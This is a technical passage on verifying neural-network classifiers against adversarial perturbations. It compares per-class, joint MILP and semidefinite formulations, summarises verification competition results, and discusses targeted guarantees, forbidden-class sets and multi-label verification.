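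*Clip-and-Verify*, whose method is part of α,β-CROWN, describes the construction using a built-in MinPool layer. The construction multiplies the logits by the margin matrix, called a "specification matrix" in the paper, and the MinPool layer then outputs the smallest margin. To require that the true class lead by more than δ, one adds a bias of −δ to each margin. The one-pixel network with its box cut down to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 has a smallest margin of 0.5, so it would pass with δ = 0.4 but not with δ = 0.6. For a property with "or", a MaxPool layer replaces the MinPool layer.

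The main text of the same paper also describes a method for working with several outputs at once. The method keeps one linear bound per condition and uses all the bounds together to cut away parts of the box that need no further search. The paper describes this for conditions joined by "and", which would be unsound if taken literally. In the one-pixel network, the lower bound on the margin over a is 1 − 0.5x, which is positive everywhere in the box. Cutting away every image where it is positive would discard the whole box, including the counterexamples for b. The method is valid for conditions joined by "or", where a counterexample has to violate all of them, so the "and" may be a slip. A MinPool layer rules out this mistake because it leaves only one output to bound.

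### Turning other properties into robustness

Extra layers can also translate in the opposite direction, from properties that aren't about classification into robustness problems. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, does this so that ordinary attacks can search for violations.

One of their examples is DroNet, a network that steers a drone. It takes an image of 200 by 200 pixels and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. The property is that whenever this probability is at most 0.1, the angle stays within 5 degrees of straight ahead. The translation has four steps:

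1. Negate the property and write the result as a list of alternatives joined by "or". For DroNet there are two: a low collision probability with an angle below −5 degrees, and a low collision probability with an angle above 5 degrees. Each alternative becomes a separate problem.
2. Write each alternative as linear inequalities joined by "and". They may involve the network's inputs as well as its outputs.
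3. Put a linear layer in front of the network that maps numbers between 0 and 1 to the permitted range of each input.
4. Add a layer after the network with one ReLU per inequality, which outputs 0 if the inequality holds and a positive number otherwise. The first output of the new network is the sum of these ReLUs, and the second is always 0.

The result is a two-class classifier. It is robust if the first output is greater than the second for every input, and the original property holds exactly when all the new classifiers are robust. The sum can't fall below 0, so every violation is a tie between the two outputs, and the attack has to count a tie as a success.

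For general robustness, this method produces K − 1 problems, one for each alternative in the negated property. It is therefore a form of per-class checking, whereas the canonical form produces one problem. For class b in the one-pixel network, the first output is max(0, m_b). It equals 1.75 at x = 0 and 0 at x = −1, so it shows that the property is violated at x = −1 but not by how much.

Shriver and colleagues ran five attacks and a fuzzer, a program that tries random inputs, with a limit of one hour per problem. They compared them with verifiers such as Reluplex, Planet and Neurify:

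- On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the verifiers did best, but the attacks and fuzzer found three violations that the verifiers had missed.
- On 100 problems from two networks that steer a car, the verifiers found 33 violations. The attacks found 82, including all of those 33.
- On 20 MNIST problems, the verifiers found 17 violations, while two attacks and the fuzzer each found all 20. A typical property was that the scores of two given digits are always closer to each other than to the score of a third.
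- On ten DroNet problems, the verifiers found nothing and two of the attacks found all ten violations.

The median time to find a violation was 16 seconds. Network size had little effect on how long the attacks took. The median was 20.2 seconds for the smaller steering network, which has about 10,000 neurons, and 20.7 seconds for the larger one, which has about 83,000.

These results show that the translation makes attacks useful for many more properties, but they are a weak test of verifiers. The verifiers failed on DroNet because they didn't support its skip connections, and one of them, ERAN, is designed only to prove properties. Attacks don't need the translation for general robustness, because an untargeted attack already looks for any wrong class.

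*DNNV*, by the same researchers, uses the translation to let verifiers check properties they don't support directly. MIPVerify, for example, accepts only robustness problems, so it needs the translation to check that whenever a clothing classifier predicts "coat", the score for "pullover" is at least as high as the score for "sneaker". Out of 223 feasible pairs of a verifier and a benchmark, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 with it. Part of this gain comes from DNNV's other functions, which simplify networks and convert file formats.

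*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) also edits networks automatically to produce queries that existing verifiers accept. It extends the approach to properties that involve several networks, which even the winning tools of the yearly competition can't handle directly.

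## Bounds and running time: one joint problem or many small ones

Per-class checks, a joint MILP and extra layers all give the same answer if the solver finishes. They differ in the bounds they give when the solver runs out of time or uses a relaxation of the ReLUs and the class choice. Weaker bounds make a complete verifier branch more and an incomplete one return "unknown" more often.

### Joining the classes can't tighten the relaxation

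Let R be the set of all combinations of pixel values, hidden outputs and logits that the linear relaxation of the network allows. Suppose both approaches use the same R, with the same bounds on every neuron and logit. For each wrong class k, the per-class bound L_k is the smallest value of z_y − z_k on R. The linear relaxation of the joint MILP lets the selection variables take fractional values, and its minimum is never higher than the lowest L_k.

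To see this, let t be the class with the lowest bound, and take a point of R where z_y − z_t = L_t. No other wrong logit z_k can be higher than z_t there, because z_y − z_k would then be below L_t, and so would L_k. We can therefore set m, the variable for the highest wrong logit, to z_t, s_t to 1 and the other selection variables to 0. This satisfies every constraint of the joint program, because the constants C_k are large enough for any logits within their bounds. The objective z_y − m then equals L_t, so the joint minimum is at most L_t.

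The same argument covers the extra layers. If each added ReLU takes its true output at the point just described, the last layer outputs the smallest margin, L_t. The relaxed minimum of the extended network is therefore also at most L_t.

Branching on the selection variables restores the per-class problems. Setting s_t = 1 forces m = z_t, which leaves the check for t plus the condition that t has the highest wrong logit. With ten classes, separating all nine wrong classes takes up to 17 linear programs, one for each wrong class and eight for groups of them. The solver needs fewer if the bound for a whole group is already positive. If it branches on the ReLUs first, the class choice is still fractional in each branch.

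A joint formulation can therefore save time by sharing work between classes, but its relaxation can't prove anything that the separate relaxations can't. The joint bound is sometimes just as tight. In the one-pixel network, the relaxed joint program gives −0.25, the same as the check for b.

### Fractional selection variables

A network without any ReLUs is enough to show a loss. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the logits be

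y = x + 0.2 and a = b = x

Both margins are 0.2 for every x, so each per-class bound is exactly 0.2. In the joint program, a and b each range from −1 to 1, so C_a = C_b = 2. With s_a = s_b = ½, the constraints on m become

m ≤ x + 2·(1 − ½) = x + 1

The relaxation therefore allows m = x + 1, even though the highest wrong logit is x. The objective is then x + 0.2 − (x + 1) = −0.8, so the relaxation fails to prove the network robust, although the separate checks prove it immediately.

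The bound gets worse with more classes. If n wrong classes all have the logit x, the solver can set every selection variable to 1/n, and the bound falls to 0.2 − 2(1 − 1/n). This is about −1.58 for nine wrong classes and −1.78 for 99.

The loss comes from the ranges of the logits, which are wide only because all three logits move together with x. We can instead subtract first and select the smallest margin, w:

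- w ≤ (margin over k) for every wrong class k
- w ≥ (margin over k) − E_k·(1 − s_k) for every wrong class k

Here E_k is the highest possible margin over k minus the lowest possible margin over any other wrong class. Both margins are always 0.2 in the example, so E_k = 0 and the relaxation gives the exact answer, 0.2.

### A relaxed minimum

Working with margins doesn't help if the margins themselves vary. Suppose two margins p and q can each take any value from 0.1 to 1, independently of each other. Separate bounds give 0.1 for both, which proves robustness. The extra layers compute

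min(p, q) = p − max(0, p − q)

The input of the ReLU, p − q, ranges from −0.9 to 0.9, so the upper edge of its triangle is 0.5(p − q + 0.9). The relaxed output can be as low as

p − 0.5(p − q + 0.9) = 0.5(p + q) − 0.45

which is −0.35 at p = q = 0.1. The real ReLU outputs 0 there, but the triangle allows 0.45. Selecting the smallest margin with two selection variables gives −0.35 as well, since E is 0.9 for both margins and half of that is 0.45.

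One split on whether p ≥ q fixes the bound, because the output is q if p ≥ q and p otherwise, and both are at least 0.1. A network with many classes needs many such splits, because the error accumulates with each round in the tree of minima. If the verifier takes the range of each new ReLU from the relaxation, the bound is −0.35 for two margins, −1.03 for four, −2.04 for eight and about −51 for 1,024, although every margin is at least 0.1.

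No other arrangement of ReLUs avoids the problem completely. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that no finite ReLU network can compute the maximum or minimum of two numbers so that the triangle relaxation gives the exact range on every box. They note that this is surprising because the exact range is trivial to work out by hand. An earlier result they cite shows that a network that only approximates the function can give bounds as close to the exact range as one likes, even with plain intervals.

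In practice, adding the constraint w ≥ 0.1 restores the bound. The constraint is valid because the layers compute a minimum, and the smallest of several numbers can't be below the smallest of their lower bounds. A verifier with a built-in minimum layer can apply this rule automatically, but only after computing a lower bound for every class, as the separate checks do.

Agate, a prototype in the 2026 competition, merges all the alternatives of a property into one network. It came last in the main track, but that is weak evidence against merging. The tool used only basic interval bounds, and according to its developer's account in the report by Ladner and colleagues, a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

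### Semidefinite relaxations

So far the relaxations have been linear. Semidefinite relaxations are usually tighter and much slower, so it matters more how many of them a verifier has to solve. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, introduced the version on which most later work builds. They start from the fact that h = max(0, v) is the only number that satisfies

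h ≥ 0, h ≥ v and h·(h − v) = 0

The third condition contains products of variables. The method gives each product of two entries from the list (1, pixels, hidden outputs) its own variable and arranges these variables in a matrix P. For a real image, each row of P is a multiple of the first row, so the matrix has rank one. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so the relaxation replaces it with the weaker condition that P is *positive semidefinite*, which means that u·P·u is at least 0 for every vector u. Minimising a linear expression over such matrices is a *semidefinite program* (SDP), a convex problem.

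Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the gain with two ReLUs,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the largest possible value of h₁ + h₂ is 2. The triangle relaxation allows 3, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 it lets each ReLU output 1.5. The semidefinite relaxation allows only 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Its matrix encodes that (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4, so the two ReLU inputs can't both be far from 0. The triangle relaxation doesn't use this constraint because it handles each ReLU separately. For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is tighter, and later methods use both together.

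The matrix has a row for every pixel and every ReLU. Chiu and Zhang point out that even for an MNIST classifier with one layer of 200 ReLUs, the matrix has about a million entries, close to the limit of a standard solver. The solver's worst-case time grows with the sixth power of the number of rows, so doubling the rows can multiply the time by 64. Raghunathan and colleagues solve one such program for each wrong class.

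### A joint semidefinite model

Boyer and colleagues replace these K − 1 programs with one. Their exact model has a binary variable β_k for each wrong class, and the β_k add up to 1. It minimises

z_y − Σ_k β_k·z_k

over the images in the box and the choice of β. They prove that the optimum equals the smallest of the K − 1 targeted optima. If β_k = 1, the problem is the targeted one for k, and the solver is free to choose k. A lower bound of at least 0 on the joint problem therefore proves general robustness.

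The relaxation adds the β_k to the list from which the matrix is built, so the products β_k·h become entries. The model uses a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers instead of one large matrix, and requires the entries that these matrices share to agree. The β_k appear only in the last one.

#### Cuts

A cut is an extra constraint that removes points from the relaxation without removing the true optimum. Many of the cuts here follow from the fact that the product of two non-negative expressions is non-negative. If β lies between 0 and 1 and z lies between L and U, then β·(z − L) ≥ 0, so β·z ≥ L·β. Pairing each bound on β with each bound on z gives four such inequalities, known as McCormick cuts. Multiplying other pairs of constraints, such as the edges of two triangles, gives *RLT cuts* (from "reformulation-linearization technique"). These are so numerous that a solver can often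 use only a fraction of them.

Three further kinds of cut link the classes to each other. The simplest requires β_j·β_k = 0 for different classes, since only one can be selected. The second, for two wrong classes t and k, is

β_t·z_t ≥ z_k − (1 − β_t)·U_k

If β_t = 1, the selected class must score at least as high as k. If β_t = 0, the cut only repeats that z_k is at most U_k. The third combines the bounds on both logits:

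(1 − β_k − β_t)·(z_k − L_k) + β_t·(U_t − z_t) ≥ 0

The cut β_j·β_k = 0 raises the bound in the first example above to 0.2, the same as in the separate checks. With McCormick cuts alone, β_a = β_b = ½ and x = 0 again give −0.8. The model also requires β_k² = β_k, so with the cut, the square of (Σβ_k − 1) is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. In a positive semidefinite matrix, an expression whose square is 0 also has a product of 0 with every variable. Therefore β_a·x + β_b·x = x, and the bound is x + 0.2 − x = 0.2.

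Even with all these cuts, the joint relaxation can't give a tighter bound than the weakest targeted relaxation with the same constraints on the network. The earlier proof still applies, because the best matrix for the worst class t, together with β_t = 1, satisfies every cut.

#### Pruning

The model is made smaller by dropping any wrong class if another wrong class always scores at least as high, the same rule Tjeng and colleagues used. It also leaves out stable ReLUs. The inactive ones drop out, and a weighted sum of earlier values replaces each active one. For two neighbouring layers with 60 stably active and 40 unstable ReLUs each, removing the stable ones shrinks the matrix from 201 × 201 to 81 × 81.

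However, removing active ReLUs weakens the bound. The substitution creates products between non-adjacent layers, which the small matrices don't contain. Boyer and colleagues replace these missing products with McCormick bounds, which turns some equations into looser inequalities. They leave the last hidden layer intact because it determines the objective.

### The measurements

Boyer and colleagues compared their joint model with three targeted methods. The first is the original method of Raghunathan and colleagues. The second is a layered method that uses the small matrices and the triangle constraints, and the third adds 10% of the RLT cuts to the second. The joint model used all the RLT cuts on two networks and 60% of them on the third network, 9x200.

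The networks 9x100 (ε = 0.026) and 9x200 (ε = 0.015) classify MNIST digits, and FCNNA (ε = 0.001) classifies CIFAR-100 photographs. All three were trained on PGD attacks. The table shows how many correctly classified images each method certified against all wrong classes, and the average time per image for all classes together.

| Network | Joint | Targeted, 10% of cuts | Targeted, layered | Targeted, original |
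|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x100 (10 classes) | 25 of 96; 5,896 s | 41 of 96; 3,699 s | 41 of 96; 559 s | no rate; 6,717 s (30 images) |
| 9x200 (10 classes) | 71 of 100; 5,054 s | 56 of 100; 12,184 s | 56 of 100; 906 s | no rate; 48,817 s (30 images) |
| FCNNA (100 classes) | 121 of 139; 2,091 s | no rate; 92,776 s (one image) | no rate; 72,136 s (one image) | solver failed |

On the 9x100 network, the joint model certifies fewer images and takes longer than two of the other methods. One of them, the layered method, certifies 16 more images in less than a tenth of the time. On 9x200, the joint model certifies 15 more images than either of the other methods with a reported rate. It takes less than half as long as the method with cuts but more than five times as long as the layered method.

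With 100 classes, it takes 35 minutes, while the method with cuts takes almost 26 hours, about 44 times as long. The long times come from a single image, so this ratio is only rough. The task was also mild, with ε = 0.001, which is about a quarter of one grey level on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network classified only 139 of the 1,000 images correctly.

#### Joining, cuts and pruning

No two methods in the table differ only in whether they join the classes. The joint model also has more cuts and is the only one that removes stably active ReLUs.

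The higher certification rate on 9x200 probably comes from the larger share of RLT cuts, 60% instead of 10%. Joining can't raise the rate directly, because it never tightens the relaxation, and pruning active ReLUs loosens it further. But joining may have helped indirectly, since Boyer and colleagues argue that solving one program instead of nine makes so many cuts practical. They also say that cuts improve the rate of the targeted method, but the table doesn't show this. With 10% of the cuts, the targeted method certified exactly as many images as the layered method and took 7 to 13 times as long.

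On 9x100, the joint model used all the cuts and still certified fewer images. Boyer and colleagues attribute this mainly to pruning. They tested the joint model with and without pruning on ten random images, and found that pruning reduced its certification rate more than it did for the targeted methods. Joining the classes may have contributed too, since it can also loosen the bound, but the experiment doesn't test that.

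Pruning also explains part of the difference in speed. On 9x100, it reduced the running time of the targeted method with cuts by more than half. If pruning did the same on the other networks, that method would need about 6,100 seconds or less on 9x200, close to the joint model's 5,054. On the 100-class network, it would still need roughly 46,000 seconds, 22 times as long as the joint model. Joining the classes therefore seems to save little time with ten classes but a great deal with 100.

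### Growth with the number of classes

Boyer and colleagues tested more directly how the number of classes affects running time. They merged three collections of small greyscale images (handwritten characters, Japanese characters and clothing) into one with 67 classes. They trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and all 67 classes and verified one image per class with ε = 0.01. Running time rose steeply with the number of classes for the targeted method with cuts but stayed about the same for the joint model. They report only times for this test, so it doesn't show whether the joint bounds weakened as classes were added.

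They describe the layered method's time as growing exponentially with the number of classes, K. Separate checks should take time proportional to K − 1 if the network stays the same size. The figures for the method with cuts fit this, at about 1,350 seconds per wrong class on 9x200 and 940 on the 100-class network. The layered method's time per class rose from 100 to 730 seconds, but these are different networks and the second figure comes from one image.

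Dividing the joint time by the time per class shows how many classes have to be open before the joint model pays off:

| Network | Compared with 10% of cuts | Compared with layered |
|---|---|---|
| 9x100 | 15 classes | 95 classes |
| 9x200 | 4 classes | 51 classes |
| FCNNA | 3 classes | 3 classes |

A ten-class problem has only nine wrong classes, so three of the four comparisons on MNIST favour separate checks.

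The number of *open* classes matters more than K, because a verifier can eliminate classes with fast bounds before it runs the slow relaxation. With a box as small as the one used for the 100-class network, the fast bounds might eliminate most of the 99 competing classes. If two were left, the targeted method with cuts would take about 1,900 seconds, slightly less than the joint model.

The joint model also grows with K, though slowly at first. Each class adds one row to the last matrix, which is small next to hundreds of hidden units. But the McCormick cuts on the logits apply to every pair of a selection variable and a logit, and two of the cuts that link classes apply to every ordered pair of wrong classes. Together, these cuts add about 59,000 constraints with 100 classes and about 6 million with 1,000, unless bounds eliminate most of the classes first. Boyer and colleagues' largest test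 has 100 classes.

### Bound propagation on many classes

Their comparison doesn't include a verifier based on bound propagation, although they use α,β-CROWN to compute the neuron bounds. Such verifiers handle many classes quickly without a joint model. In the 2026 competition each tool had 100 seconds per task on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, and each task covered every wrong class. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the best tool on each benchmark:

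| Benchmark | Classes | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |

α,β-CROWN was the best tool on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, it solved one task fewer than Vibecheck, a new verifier written largely with an AI coding assistant. The benchmark proposers had removed the images that simple bound propagation could verify, so the remaining tasks were harder than average. TinyImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 but had fewer unsolved tasks, which suggests that the number of classes wasn't the main difficulty, although the images and network weights also differ.

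Individual proofs can take far less time than the limit. In the 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues, three tools proved one CIFAR-100 task in 7 to 9 seconds each, and two tools needed 28 and 71 seconds on another. At the largest scale, α,β-CROWN in 2026 proved all 18 properties of an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The time limits for these tasks added up to six hours, and some of the properties allow only a single pixel to change.

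The speed comes from processing all the margins in parallel and sharing the hidden bounds between them. Extra classes add only output neurons, which hidden neurons usually outnumber by several orders of magnitude, according to *Clip-and-Verify*. *Clip-and-Verify* also compares its GPU routine for tightening bounds with a commercial linear-programming solver stopped after ten iterations. The routine took 0.0028 seconds per round and the solver took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy.

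Branching seems essential on these benchmarks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, runs an attack and then bound propagation without branching. It found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet but proved no image robust on either.

Semidefinite bounds can still be useful despite these results. The competition's CIFAR-100 networks were trained with the help of bound propagation, which makes them easier to verify by that method, whereas Boyer and colleagues' networks were trained only against attacks. Chiu and Zhang studied a network of the second kind, but limited the overall Euclidean size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Attacks showed that the network's accuracy under perturbation was at most 77.4%. A linear relaxation certified 20.9%, and the version of α,β-CROWN available at the time certified 67.2%. Chiu and Zhang's own method,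 a variant of the semidefinite relaxation that needs less computation, certified 76.2%. It handles each wrong class separately.

Boyer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using their joint model to compute the bounds inside branch and bound. Each split makes more ReLUs stable, so pruning would shrink the model as the search goes deeper. But each bound takes more than half an hour on all three networks, so the search could make only a handful of splits before the model became much smaller.

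## When a targeted guarantee is the one wanted

General robustness treats every wrong prediction as equally bad. Guo and colleagues question this for a self-driving car, where a controller acts on the prediction and only the resulting driving matters. Mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable there, but mistaking it for a car isn't. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) makes the same argument with a dog, a cat and a truck. If the self-driving car brakes for either animal, a dog image that fails general robustness only because it can be misclassified as a cat is no cause for concern, but it still lowers the network's score.

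### A set of forbidden classes

Let F be the set of classes that the network must not predict for a given image. The other classes, including the true class y, are allowed. The property holds if the network predicts no class in F for any image in the box. The network assigns any counterexample to some class t in F, so one check per forbidden class is enough. With 1,000 classes and five forbidden ones, this takes five checks instead of the 999 for general robustness.

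The check for t looks for an image on which

z_t(x′) ≥ z_a(x′) for every allowed class a

The check for a forbidden class t can ignore the other forbidden classes, because if one of them scores even higher than t, the network still predicts a forbidden class. That leaves K − |F| inequalities joined by "and", where K is the total number of classes and |F| is the number of forbidden ones. If F contains every wrong class, only the correct class y is allowed, and the check becomes the pairwise one. If F contains only t, it is the full top-class check.

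The pairwise check is too strict when some wrong classes are allowed, because it reports a counterexample whenever "truck" outscores "dog", even if the network predicts "cat". A proof from the pairwise check is still valid, so a verifier can try that check first and run the longer one only if it fails.

A verifier that accepts only one linear condition can also compare t with an average of allowed logits. For example, let x range from −1 to 1, with

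dog = x + 0.1, cat = −x and truck = −0.5

The truck outscores the dog when x is below −0.6 and the cat when x is above 0.5, so neither comparison alone gives a proof. But the dog and cat logits always average 0.05, so the higher of the two is at least 0.05 and the network never predicts "truck".

Zhang and Evans use an early version of forbidden sets in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018). They give each true class its own set of costly targets and certify an image if the lower bound on its margin is at least 0 for every target in the set. Each bound compares the true class with only one target, so an image can miss certification because of a harmless error.

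Zhang and Evans also allow a different cost for each error and add up the costs of all targets with a negative bound. If mistaking a dog for a cat costs 1 and mistaking it for a truck costs 10, a dog image with negative bounds for both targets has a total cost of 11. But the network predicts only one class per image, so no single mistake can cost more than 10.

### What a list can miss

The main objection to forbidden sets is that the proof covers only the confusions that someone thought to forbid. Ten classes have 90 pairs of a true class and a wrong class, and 1,000 classes have 999,000, too many to review one by one. Designers would have to forbid whole groups, such as all vehicle labels for images of animals, and a mistake in the grouping would leave a gap in the guarantee.

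The right list also depends on the rest of the system. Suppose an engineer reprograms the controller to expect cats, but not dogs, to jump out of the way. Mistaking a dog for a cat is now dangerous, although the network and its proof haven't changed. General robustness avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the controller does with each class.

If someone notices that a class is missing from the list of targets, adding it takes only one more check per image, because a proof that the network never predicts t stays valid when the list grows. A general proof makes the list unnecessary where it succeeds, so the list is most useful for images on which the general proof fails or takes too long.

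### From targeted scores to a general score

Readers may also mistake a targeted score for a general one. Suppose a network has ten classes and, for each of the nine wrong classes, 98% of the correctly classified images are robust against that class. If the same 2% of images fail every time, 98% are generally robust. If the nine groups of failures don't overlap, 18% of the images fail at least once and only 82% are generally robust.

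More generally, if f_k is the share of images that fail against class k, then

largest f_k ≤ share that fails general robustness ≤ sum of all f_k

If the nine failures were independent, the general score would be 0.98⁹, or about 83.4%. They probably overlap more than independent failures would, because an image whose true class leads only narrowly is likely to be vulnerable to several classes.

The range of possible general scores widens as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, a score of 99.9% against each target is compatible with a general score anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%. Anyone who has run all the checks can get the general score by counting the images that passed every one, which takes no further verification.

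Testing each image against one random target isn't enough to determine that count. With nine wrong classes, an image that is vulnerable to only one of them passes with probability 8/9. A score of 98% on such a test estimates the average of the nine targeted scores, so apart from sampling error, the general score could again be anywhere from 82% to 98%.

Publishing a general score alongside the targeted one helps. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reports certified overall accuracy and certified robustness against the serious errors. Its method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The tests range from protecting one true class against a single wrong label to protecting several true classes against every wrong label.

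### Benchmarks with one target per image

Random targets were once common in research on faster verifiers. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second neural network to choose which ReLU a branch-and-bound verifier should split next. For each correctly classified CIFAR-10 image, they drew one wrong class at random and checked whether the correct class scored higher than that one throughout the box.

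Lu and Kumar chose ε separately for each problem, keeping only values for which an existing method, BaBSR, either found a proof or ran out of time. Because this excluded every problem for which BaBSR found a counterexample, a robustness rate would have been meaningless, and they reported running times, numbers of branches and timeouts instead. On the 426 hardest problems for their smallest network, the learned choice of splits cut the average time from 3,128 to 1,577 seconds and the share of timeouts from 41% to 22%. One target per image was enough for this comparison, because both methods faced the same problems.

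The competition benchmark OVAL21 uses three networks of similar design but tests general robustness. It has ten images per network, each with its own ε (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*). One search finds the largest ε at which an attack still fails, and another finds the smallest ε at which simple bounds no longer prove robustness. The benchmark sets ε two-thirds of the way from the lower result to the higher one. The problems are hard by design, so the share that a tool proves isn't a robustness rate for ordinary images either.

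*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) kept the benchmark in its general form, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) still uses the benchmark's three networks.

One of the seven image benchmarks in the 2021 competition was targeted. The Marabou team proposed it and always used the next class in the numbering as the target, returning to the first class after the last. In the usual CIFAR-10 order, the target for "dog" is "frog" and the target for "truck" is "airplane", so the benchmark never tests whether a dog can be misclassified as a truck. The targets are easy to reproduce, but they are unrelated to which mistakes are harmful.

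### A targeted guarantee over all inputs

Forbidden classes can also be part of a guarantee that covers every possible image, not just those in a box around one image. Like Cheng and colleagues, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen consider only images that the network classifies with enough confidence, because a tiny change can alter the prediction for an image close to the boundary between two classes. They define the confidence in a class c as its logit minus the highest other logit.

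A network is *δ-globally robust* for c if no permitted change alters the prediction on any image whose confidence in c is at least δ. The targeted version rules out only changes that make the network predict t. This is the top-class version, which the dog and truck example requires. The verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest δ for which the guarantee holds, because a smaller δ covers more images.

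#### The encoding

VHAGaR searches for the most confident image that a permitted change can still turn into t. Its mixed-integer program contains two copies of the network, one for the original image x and one for the changed image x′. Further constraints describe how x′ may differ from x. The program is

maximise δ, subject to

- z_c(x) − z_k(x) ≥ δ for every class k other than c
- z_t(x′) − z_k(x′) > 0 for every class k other than t

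If the maximum is 5, for example, the guarantee holds for every image with a confidence above 5. All the conditions on the logits must hold at the same time, so the program needs no selection variables. For a set of forbidden classes, which can contain one, several or all of the wrong classes, VHAGaR solves one program per class and takes the largest δ.

The second copy of the network doubles the number of binary variables, so a naive search over n ReLUs has up to 2²ⁿ cases instead of 2ⁿ. VHAGaR reduces this number by finding relations between the copies. For example, if the change only blackens one pixel, a hidden unit that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so its two binary variables must be equal. VHAGaR also attacks many images at once to find a good starting value for δ, which lets the solver skip all lower values. If the solver runs out of time, it still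 returns a lower and an upper bound on δ.

#### The results

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested small networks, with 20 to 2,077 neurons, on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The changes to the images included the usual ones of up to ε per pixel, as well as brightness, black squares, shifts and rotations. With a limit of three hours per pair of classes, the average gap between VHAGaR's two bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, which they had extended to search for δ. VHAGaR was also about 130 times faster.

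The required confidence depends strongly on the target. On one MNIST network, a black square of 5 by 5 pixels near the centre of the image can't turn a 5 into a 4 if the confidence in 5 is above 2, but ruling out a 0 requires a confidence above 13. The general guarantee has to cover the worst target, so its threshold is at least 13.

The general guarantee probably covers few real images of a 5, if any, while the guarantee against 4 covers all those with a confidence above 2. The highest confidence any input can produce on this network is about 39, and the most confident real digits reach only about 30% of that, or roughly 12. Those figures summarise all the digits, so the limit for 5 may differ.

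Even the targeted guarantee is of little use for some changes. For shifts of one to three pixels in each direction, the average targeted threshold on the same network is 93% of the highest possible confidence, far above what real digits reach. The thresholds are this high partly because the guarantee covers every possible input, including meaningless noise.

### Images with several labels

A multi-label classifier lists everything it recognises in an image, such as a dog, a car and a pedestrian in a street scene. An attack can add or remove a label. Losing "pedestrian" could be dangerous, while adding "cloud" probably isn't, so requiring the whole list to stay unchanged may be too strict.

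In *Robustness Verification of Multi-label Neural Network Classifiers*, Mour and Drachsler-Cohen (2024) present MuLLoC, a verifier that determines separately for each label whether it is robust throughout a neighbourhood of images. They write that no earlier deterministic verifier had done this, and that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of labels times the number of predicted labels.

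Verification is harder when a network predicts several labels instead of one. For example, a network might have 20 labels and predict the three with the highest scores. A predicted label drops off the list if any three others overtake it on the same image. The 19 other labels form 969 groups of three, so checking each group separately would take a long time. A joint program can cover all the groups with selection variables that add up to 3 instead of 1.

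MuLLoC first tries quicker queries. Some sample images from the neighbourhood, and a label that changes on any sample is not robust. Others use numerical optimisation or a MILP to compare labels in pairs. In the example with 20 labels, a label that always outscores 17 others can't leave the list, because only two labels could overtake it. A label that always scores below three particular others can't enter the list.

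Pairwise comparisons can't decide every label, because several other labels may each outscore a given label on some image without any three of them doing so on the same image. For labels the quick queries leave undecided, MuLLoC uses an exact mixed-integer encoding designed for multi-label classifiers. In tests on convolutional networks for three image collections, the quick queries decided 96.84% of the labels. Classifying all the labels took 23.22 minutes on average.

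Other certificates for multi-label classifiers guarantee different things. *MultiGuard* (2022), by Jia, Qu and Gong, uses randomized smoothing to guarantee that at least a certain number of the true labels stay on the list. If two of three are guaranteed to stay, the missing one could still be "pedestrian". *PatchDEMUX* (2025), by Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, certifies multi-label classifiers against patches, which can alter pixels in any way but only within a limited area of the image.
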